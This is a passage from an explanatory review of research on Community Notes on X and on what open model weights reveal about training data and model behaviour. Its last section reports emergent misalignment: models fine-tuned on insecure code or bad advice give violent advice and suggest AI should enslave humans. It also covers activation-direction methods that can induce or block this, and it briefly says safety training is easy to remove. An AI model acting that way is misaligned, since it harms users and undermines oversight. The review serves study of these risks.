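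Community Notes can be even slower in a crisis. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the research organisation ISD, examined widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Only 10% of the claims in its sample received a visible note, after 46 hours on average.

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) studied 237,677 posts for *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*. They matched posts that received a visible note with similar posts whose notes never appeared, and compared how reposting changed in each group. Over the next twelve hours, a visible note cut reposts by 62% on average. It also roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

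Another team, Slaughter and colleagues, compared posts that had notes with artificial stand-ins for the same posts without notes. Their paper, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), reported a 46% drop in reposts, according to Miller and colleagues. Neither team could assign notes at random, so posts with and without notes may have differed in ways the researchers missed. Still, the two teams used different methods and both found evidence of a large effect.

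These percentages cover only the reposts that come after the note. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found that posts with visible notes typically received half of their first 36 hours' reposts in about six hours, while the median note took 18 hours to appear. If a post has already had 80% of its reposts when the note arrives, a 62% cut in the remaining 20% reduces the total by only about 12%. This may help explain a result in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023). After the program expanded, engagement fell in parallel for misleading posts and for fact-checked posts that were not misleading, so the researchers could not attribute the drop to the notes.

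### Notes that appear and then vanish

The software keeps recalculating scores as ratings arrive, so a visible note can later disappear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs followed 43,782 notes that became visible between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Notes disappeared more often if they were about health or politics, or if they were on posts by accounts with many followers.

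Publicity seems to be part of the reason. Ratings rose by 39% as soon as a note appeared. People who had usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, while those who had usually disagreed became more negative. The split was widest for notes that later vanished.

The researchers then re-ran X's algorithm without the ratings that the author's usual opponents had given after the note appeared. Helpfulness scores rose, and rose most for the notes that had vanished. This experiment required the data as well as the code. The excluded ratings affected the outcome, but they were not necessarily unfair, since removing a note's critics tends to raise its score. The researchers suspect political bias because the opponents turned especially against notes that cited high-quality sources, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether this was honest disagreement or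 an organised campaign.

Reporters have found campaigns against notes by looking outside the published data. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that passed the threshold for display within about three hours. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later it was no longer visible. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty similar appeals on that channel and one other.

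*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small number of very active people can also have a large influence. The finding comes from running X's official code on all the data from January 2021 to December 2025.

### What notes use as evidence

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system, implying that volunteers could do the job without them. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* They sorted the links in 664,000 English-language notes by type of source. At least 5% of the notes cited a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they found unhelpful.

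Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted notes in all languages and found a lower figure, 3.5%. They looked for the websites of known fact-checking organisations, while Borenstein and colleagues also counted any link whose address contained a phrase such as "fact-check". Both teams found that notes with these links did better. In the United States, 21% of them became visible.

Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checkers. The percentages alone do not show this, because more than nine in ten helpful notes cite no fact-check, but the case is stronger for complicated claims. Notes on posts that belonged to a wider narrative or conspiracy theory were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers, probably because volunteers cannot easily research such claims themselves. Some notes may also draw on fact-checkers' work without linking to it.

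### Did the new algorithm change the raters?

Since the data go back to the majority-rule period, Bertani and colleagues could compare how raters behaved before and after the switch. They studied 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. After the change, contributors split less neatly into two opposing camps, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. The pattern held for people who were active in both periods, so newcomers cannot fully explain it, though other changes on the platform might.

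It is less clear that the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The model's estimates of helpfulness did not change significantly either.

Bertani and colleagues suggest that the rise in negative ratings may come from another of X's rules. Before contributors can write notes, they must earn points by rating other notes in line with the eventual verdict. Rating a bad note as unhelpful is a quick way to earn them, because one obvious flaw justifies the rating, while a careful rater has to check a good note's sources. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) used the public code and data to study this rule's introduction, then tested a proposed fix, a different scoring model, on X's past ratings.

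### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI programs to propose notes, though human contributors still rate them. The most productive program is X's own Community Writer, which uses versions of the Grok language model. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that became visible. Its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, Community Writer proposed its note first 60% of the time.

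Miller and colleagues work for X, so this is not an independent audit, but outsiders have also examined AI notes. Mantzarlis (2026) reported a similar share in *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). According to Miller and colleagues, it was slower than human writers, but its notes were better than the human average after Li and Bakker adjusted for differences in who rated them.

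People may be writing at least a tenth fewer of the notes that become visible on X than before the Community Writer launched, although X's team describes AI notes as an addition to human ones. According to the team's figures, the number of notes that became visible each day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them in September 2026, all other writers together produced about 89 notes (48% of 186) for every 100 before the launch. A fall would not prove that AI discouraged people, who might have written fewer notes anyway, but researchers could use the public data to investigate.

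### What X leaves out

Even this unusually full release has gaps, and researchers have found ways around some of them:

- **The posts.** X publishes only an identification number for each post, without its text or author. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the posts separately and could retrieve those behind 83.5% of the notes. Authors had deleted the rest, and they were more than twice as likely to delete a post if a note had appeared on it. In the remaining American posts with notes, right-leaning authors received a visible note more often than left-leaning ones (12.9% against 8.3%), but left-leaning authors may simply have deleted more.
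- **The raters.** *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) points out that nobody can trace contributors' pseudonyms to their X profiles. Researchers usually infer a person's leanings from past ratings. A Princeton University study uses participants' own X data exports, which list each note they rated and when. With a participant's consent, researchers could in principle match that list to the public ratings.
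- **The audience.** The release does not record who saw a post or its note. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues used a separate X service to count reposts minute by minute, which measures sharing but not what people read or believed.
- **Old versions.** X keeps only the latest copy of the data online. The researchers behind *Two Fault Lines* (2026) can no longer download the ratings file they used in June 2026. A volunteer set up the Birdwatch Archive to save the files every day, and *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* comes with a cleaned dataset covering the first four years.

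X also holds back data on notes' status for 48 hours, so researchers who rely on the public files cannot follow a breaking story as it happens.

### Has X responded to outside findings?

X has changed the system in ways that address problems outsiders documented, but there is little evidence that their work prompted the changes. In March 2025 X began holding back every successful note for at least 30 minutes to gather more ratings, and for up to three hours if a model predicted that the note would lose its status, so that fewer notes would appear briefly and then vanish. X credits no outside study in its change log. The 30.2% figure from Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs came after the change but used older data, so it may overstate how often notes vanish today. The extra wait also adds to the delay that other researchers had criticised.

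The AI note writers are the closest thing to a direct response. Miller and colleagues cite Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues when they explain that the effort of writing notes limits how many there are and delays them, and they present AI writing as a way to get more notes sooner.

X's openness has had a clearer influence on its competitors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that Meta based its own rating system on X's public algorithm. *Community Notes* (2025) discussed both companies' programs but concentrated on X's because X had published its algorithm and data.

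## What have open weights revealed about how models were trained?

A model's weights contain traces of its training data, even when the company keeps that data private. Outside researchers have used these traces to show that Meta's Llama 3.1 memorised entire copyrighted books, and that the training data for Alibaba's Qwen models probably included the questions of a popular mathematics test. With fully open models, researchers can also measure how often their methods give wrong results and see when in training a model changed.

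### How to test for memorised text

To test whether a model has memorised a passage, a researcher gives it the beginning and looks up the probability it assigns to each token of the true continuation. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the model will reproduce the continuation exactly:

chance = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The product shrinks quickly unless the model is almost certain of every token. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the model would reproduce the passage in about three attempts out of five. If each has a probability of 0.90, the chance is only about 0.005, or one in 200. In ordinary prose that the model wasn't trained on, many words are much harder to predict than that, so the chance is practically zero.

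Anyone with a model's weights can calculate the probability that it will reproduce a passage by running the model once over that passage. With black-box access, a researcher usually has to request the continuation repeatedly and count how often the passage appears. It takes about 300 requests to be 95% sure of seeing a passage that has a 1% chance of appearing each time.

### Whole books in Llama 3.1

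*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 14 models and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated by torrent and that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked 100 books at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including well-known titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

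The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. They counted a continuation as extracted if the chance was at least 0.1%, which requires a probability of about 87% for a typical token. Then they calculated how much of the book the extracted continuations covered.

The table shows this share for stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

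| Model and book | Chance of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter* and practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. But most models had memorised very little of most books, and Llama 3.1 70B could continue only about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from across Books3.

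High probabilities might just mean that a good model can predict what comes next, so the researchers ran two checks. They tested Llama on four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained it. In one of them, every continuation had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated, except in the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 could continue only a few widely copied quotations, such as a passage from the King James Bible.

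A model that can reproduce 50-token pieces of a book may not be able to reproduce the whole book. Cooper and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could by giving it the opening characters of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and letting it continue from its own output. They used a search method that follows several likely continuations at once, and supplied a heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The model produced a nearly perfect copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

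### What this means for copyright cases

Llama 3.1 70B contains so much of *Harry Potter* that a court might treat the model itself as a copy or a derivative work, but the same argument would fail for *Sandman Slim* because the model contains too little of it. Cooper and colleagues therefore argue that it is too simple to describe language models as giant copying machines, as authors have in American lawsuits, or to say that they contain only statistical patterns, as companies have.

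The question matters most for open-weight models, because each download could then count as distributing a copy. Damages can reach $150,000 per work, and a court could order the copies destroyed. But courts had not accepted the argument when the researchers revised their paper in 2026, and even a model that contains a copy might be fair use. The researchers, one of whom has represented AI companies in copyright cases, see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones.

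The results also make it harder for authors to sue as a group. Members of a class action must share legal and factual questions. But how much a model has memorised varies from book to book, even among books by the same author, so only some authors could prove copying.

### How long must a match be?

Llama's developers have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot be sure which texts were missing from it. Researchers can run a cleaner test on OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training period and 5,000 from 2024, after that period ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and let it continue the text.

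When prompted for only the next ten tokens, the model correctly completed 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. So roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was probably good guessing. When prompted for the next 50 tokens, it correctly completed 0.74% of the older passages and one of the newer ones, which turned out to be in the training data.

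*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that three fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any run of five words that also appears anywhere in the book. The models had 100 attempts at every excerpt and wrote about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Their prompts also included detailed plot summaries, which could give away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, but published the criticism because people planning lawsuits wanted to cite the 85–90% figure.

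Tests that count only exact copies can undercount what a model reproduces, because they miss copies with a few changed words. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found that OLMo 2 could reproduce 1.42% of a set of Wikipedia passages exactly, and 2.57% including near-copies.

A model can also contain text that no user is likely to get out of it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author and found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the older book. Only 12.3% was in passages that someone could expect to extract word for word within 100,000 attempts. Extracting the least likely passages would take several times the age of the universe, even at a thousand attempts per second. A court might look at the first figure to decide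 whether the model is a copy, and would look at the second to decide whether users can obtain copies.

### Clues in the vocabulary of gpt-oss

Memorisation tests only work for passages the researcher already has, but a model's vocabulary can reveal text that nobody thought to look for. Developers usually build the vocabulary before training, with an algorithm that starts from very small pieces of text and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. A long phrase therefore becomes a single token only if it was common in the text the developers used.

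In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. It described their training data only as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Their vocabulary of 201,088 tokens extends the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o, which researchers had already examined. According to a report reproduced in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*, more than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary came from spam websites, and many of the phrases concerned pornography or gambling.

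*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) found the same kind of tokens in gpt-oss and GPT-5. It also used GPT-4o's vocabulary to estimate that pages related to one Japanese adult-film performer made up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training data. The estimate is rough because OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from different text than it used to train the model.

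Open weights offer a way to check whether a token in a model's vocabulary also appeared in its training text. The weights include an embedding for each token, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Training changes these numbers when the token appears in the text. In *What does GPT-OSS tell us about OpenAI's training data?*, Finke calculated the size of each embedding in gpt-oss. About 936 were unusually small, which suggests that those tokens hardly ever appeared in training. Finke concluded that phrases from adult websites, by contrast, had been in OpenAI's training text and not only in its vocabulary.

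That does not prove that OpenAI trained its models on the websites themselves. The models could have picked up the phrases from GitHub, which Finke also searched, and where programmers share lists of spam terms for content filters. The size of an embedding also depends on training settings that OpenAI has not published, so it is only an approximate guide to how often a token appeared.

### Qwen and the random rewards

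Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's ability at mathematics. The model answers each question several times, a program rewards the answers that match the correct one, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If the rewards were random, the model should have nothing to learn from them.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. The same spurious rewards often did nothing for other model families, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

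Shao and colleagues suggested that training was strengthening a habit the model already had. Qwen often solved problems by writing code without running it, and random rewards increased the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. They traced the effect to a limit in the training method, which stops any one update from raising a token's probability by more than a set fraction, typically a fifth. A token at 10% can rise only to 12%. For a token at 85%, the limit would be 102%, so it has no effect. Random rewards push probabilities up and down about equally, but the limit's uneven effect could tilt the result towards whatever the model was already likely to write.

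In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the simpler explanation that the questions were in Qwen's training data. They gave the model the first part of each problem and checked whether it could supply the rest. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, including the number 2²⁴, and then solved it, while Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question.

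The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after receiving the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. Its ability to complete the questions disappeared on the last two tests in the table, which came out after Alibaba had released the model. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in the training data, since a model that was just good at guessing how mathematical questions end should have completed some of the new ones too.

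Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems, which could not have been in anyone's training data, and repeated the reward experiment. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. The researchers concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from memorised answers.

Some of the gains may also have come from how researchers posed the questions. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower when questions used the standard chat format. Training partly taught the models to handle that format, so their scores rose towards what they could already achieve without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between official results and the scores reported by Shao and colleagues and in similar papers.

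### The dispute over what caused the gains

Later experiments supported neither explanation completely. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often the limit on updates took effect when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. It never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved with the limit switched off. This counts heavily against the mechanism Shao and colleagues proposed.

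Chen and colleagues suspected that a model's existing strength mattered more. If 12 of a model's 16 answers are correct, coin tosses will reward about six right answers and two wrong ones, so training does relatively little harm. Their results fit this explanation. A stronger version of Llama, trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, also improved with random rewards, while a smaller Qwen model did not gain in the same way.

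They took these results to mean that contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, does not explain the gains. The smaller Qwen model's results show that contamination alone is not enough to produce them. But the stronger Llama's parent models also showed signs of training on MATH-500, so the experiment cannot show that a model would improve without contamination. One of the researchers works for Alibaba.

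*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, regards the cause of the random-reward results as an open question, partly because the teams used different prompts, settings and models. The evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 comes from the unfinished questions, so it does not depend on explaining those results.

### What checkpoints add

Outsiders cannot resolve the dispute with Qwen alone, because Alibaba has not published the training data or intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 has published both for OLMo 2, so *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) could test the same model at different stages of training. The paper used newly generated school-level word problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers to those exact questions.

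In one experiment, the researchers compared two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. The earlier one came from the end of pre-training, after 3.9 trillion tokens. The later one had received another 5 billion tokens in mid-training, a stage in which Ai2 adds carefully chosen text aimed at particular tasks. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and the researchers gave the answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, running each combination 16 times.

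| Which checkpoint wrote the answers | Which checkpoint they trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more even when both checkpoints learned from identical answers with identical rewards. The difference therefore cannot be due to the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, which is how the theory of Chen and colleagues would explain it. Something in the later checkpoint made it more responsive to training.

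In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. After training on these prompts with random rewards, a checkpoint from later in mid-training rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% accuracy on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could hardly have learned new mathematics from random tokens and random rewards, so the training probably brought out an ability it already had.

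These results suggest that contamination does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. The highest scores come from a few lucky runs and the average gains are much smaller, so the results do not show that such training is reliable. Mid-training may also have given the model practice on similar problems.

The checkpoints also show that models with the same test score can differ widely in how much they improve with further training. Two checkpoints both scored 3.5%, but after the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

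More pre-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a smaller model, from different points in pre-training. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same examples of how to follow instructions. Beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, further pre-training made the fine-tuned models worse both at following instructions and at standard reasoning and question-answering tests. Performance declined similarly when the researchers fine-tuned the model to handle images as well as text.

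The finding may not apply to larger models, though. The researchers saw no such decline in OLMo-7B when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they did not know whether it would appear later in training.

### What public training data adds

Outsiders who have the training data can also look for the source of a model's output. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool searches OLMo's training text for passages that match an answer word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but not that the document caused the answer, since the same words may appear in many others.

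A text's presence in the training data does not mean that the model has memorized it. Pythia, a family of fully open models from the research group EleutherAI, was trained on data that included Books3, yet Pythia 12B could reproduce almost none of *Harry Potter*. EleutherAI trained Pythia models of several sizes on the same data in the same order, so researchers can study how size affects what a model retains.

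Researchers can find some problems in training data without testing a model. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a public index of billions of online images and their captions that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* showed that the index contained links to child sexual abuse material. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel worked, said the investigation had identified hundreds of known abuse images. The researchers compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known material, and a Canadian child-protection organisation verified the matches.

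LAION, the non-profit behind the index, had filtered it for such material before release, but the filters missed these links. It withdrew the dataset immediately and published a cleaned version eight months later, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. LAION worked with child-protection groups to remove 2,236 links, including 1,008 that the Stanford team had found, 404 Media reported.

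Thiel could examine the index only because LAION had published it, but told Fortune in 2023 that a dataset covering the whole internet should have stayed within a research project unless someone had checked it much more carefully. Cleaning the index did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. At the time of the report, other companies' applications still contained an older version of Stable Diffusion.

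## What have open weights revealed about how models behave?

Outside researchers have used open weights to study how training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful on unrelated subjects, and have traced part of the effect to specific computations. They have also identified political topics that Chinese models avoid, and a US government body has tested these models without needing the developers' permission. Some findings are disputed, including how often the harmful behaviour appears and whether it has a single internal cause.

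### Reading, changing and retraining a model

Researchers call the numbers that a model's layers produce for each token activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the text. Someone with the weights can do three things that a chat window does not allow:

- They can read the activations and compare them for different questions or answers.
- They can change the activations while the model is running and see whether its answer changes.
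- They can retrain the model on any data they like and inspect it at any point.

Many studies look for a "direction", which is a pattern in the activations that accompanies some behaviour. A researcher collects harmful and harmless answers to the same questions, averages the activations for each group and subtracts:

direction = average activation for harmful answers − average activation for harmless answers

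The researcher then scales the result to a length of 1. If v is the scaled direction and h is the activation for one token, the researcher can make three calculations:

- h · v measures how strongly the pattern is present.
- h − (h · v)v removes the pattern and leaves the rest of the activation alone.
- h + s × v adds the pattern with a chosen strength, s.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction was (1, 0). The pattern's strength would be 3. Removing the pattern would leave (0, 4), and adding it to the original activation with a strength of 2 would give (5, 4). Real activations are much longer. Qwen2.5-14B, which several of these studies use, has 5,120 numbers per token.

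A direction found this way shows only a correlation, because harmful answers may also differ from harmless ones in style or content. Researchers therefore remove the direction and check whether the model gives fewer harmful answers. They often repeat the test with a random change of the same size, since any change might alter the model's behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Nature Asia's press summary *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the results when *Nature* published the study. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as violent advice, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned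 model sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

The team also ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and fine-tuning on the same flawed code mostly did not either when the request presented it as material for a security course. The flaws alone were therefore not enough, and the apparent intention behind them seemed to matter. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

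Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service, so they could not see what had changed inside the model. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, which has open weights, so anyone could repeat that part of the experiment and examine the changes.

The 20% figure depends on the choice of questions. Nadaf, an independent researcher, points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that it comes from eight selected questions. On a list of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

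The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how the answers are graded. Betley and colleagues used a language model as a judge to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, with the coherence minimum meant to exclude gibberish. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded one set of answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly on the threshold counted.

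Even harmless training data can produce a few misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for badly played music, and judged 5.88% of its coherent answers misaligned. When they used crude but harmless jokes and remarks about bodily functions instead, the rate was 4.52%. A low rate after training on insecure code may therefore occur because the data is unusual, not because it is harmful.

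### Does insecure code have the same effect on open models?

The largest comparison so far suggests that training on insecure code often does not cause emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. On the original eight questions, the average misalignment rate was 0.00 after training on insecure code and 0.18 after training on incorrect financial advice, so the models were capable of emergent misalignment. The eight models did not include any in which Betley and colleagues had found the strongest effect, and each was trained for only one pass through each dataset.

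Domingues and colleagues also tested the models on 3,202 questions and tasks covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data, then measured each change as a share of the worst change possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model gave deceptive answers 60% of the time before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the shift would be 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 0.5. By this measure, fine-tuning on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18, which the original eight questions did not detect.

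The average shift varied widely between models, at 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. Ministral had also become worse at ordinary tasks, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8 may have changed little because of how the researchers trained it. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones, but in 48 of the model's 64 layers these were not applied to the part that combines information from different tokens.

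Nadaf had trouble reproducing the original control. In Qwen2.5-14B, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while the educational version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so if anything the order was reversed. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction by using the weights to calculate how the first training step would change the model's preference for harmful answers. This difference suggests that the model responds to apparent intention even when the effect is too weak to see in its answers.

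The evidence that narrow training can cause broad misalignment, known as emergent misalignment, is strong, but training on insecure code does not reliably produce it in open models. Most later work trains models on bad advice instead. Researchers using open weights have also found that safety training is easy to remove, which Domingues and colleagues treat as a separate problem from emergent misalignment.

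### Is there one internal cause?

In 2025 researchers fine-tuned small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They extracted a direction for misalignment from each model and compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Most of the scores were above 0.8, which suggested that different kinds of bad training might all work through the same internal pattern.

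Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the model that produce this pattern. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the same three kinds of advice. The attention mechanism in each layer has 16 units, called heads. The researchers put each head's output from a misaligned copy into the original model, one at a time, and measured how far the activations moved in the misaligned direction. Three heads were among the five that moved the activations furthest in all three copies.

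They then ran the test in reverse, replacing the outputs of a misaligned copy's top five heads with those of the original model while the copy answered questions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No change | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
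| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent, so the drop is unlikely to come from general damage to the model. But the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, and some misalignment remained in every case.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that misalignment has a single direction inside a model. They fine-tuned copies of the fully open Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on different data. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When they removed a medical-advice model's own direction, its misalignment rate fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. When they instead removed an insecure-code model's direction from the medical-advice model, the rate rose to 15.28%. A developer who relied on one universal direction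 as a safeguard could make a model more misaligned.

The form of the training data seems to explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Such changes cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. This limits what Haseeb and Tahir's result can show. All three of their datasets consisted of advice, so the models may share attention heads because their training data had the same form.

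Li and colleagues could also predict which questions would draw the most harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations for 822 questions and for the training prompts. The closer a question was to the average training prompt, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This pattern did not appear consistently when the researchers instead told models to act evil. They conclude that fine-tuning does not just switch the model to a general "evil persona".

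### Stopping misalignment during training

Nadaf argues for a different kind of persona. Nadaf ran the same answers through the original Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted a small group of directions from these differences for each of four unrelated subjects, including code, and found that the groups overlapped far more than chance would predict.

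Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the directions can cause misalignment. It is weaker evidence for a practical defence, because the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may partly explain why blocking prevented broad harm. Attempts to remove the pattern from the weights after fine-tuning did not work. All the results come from one model.

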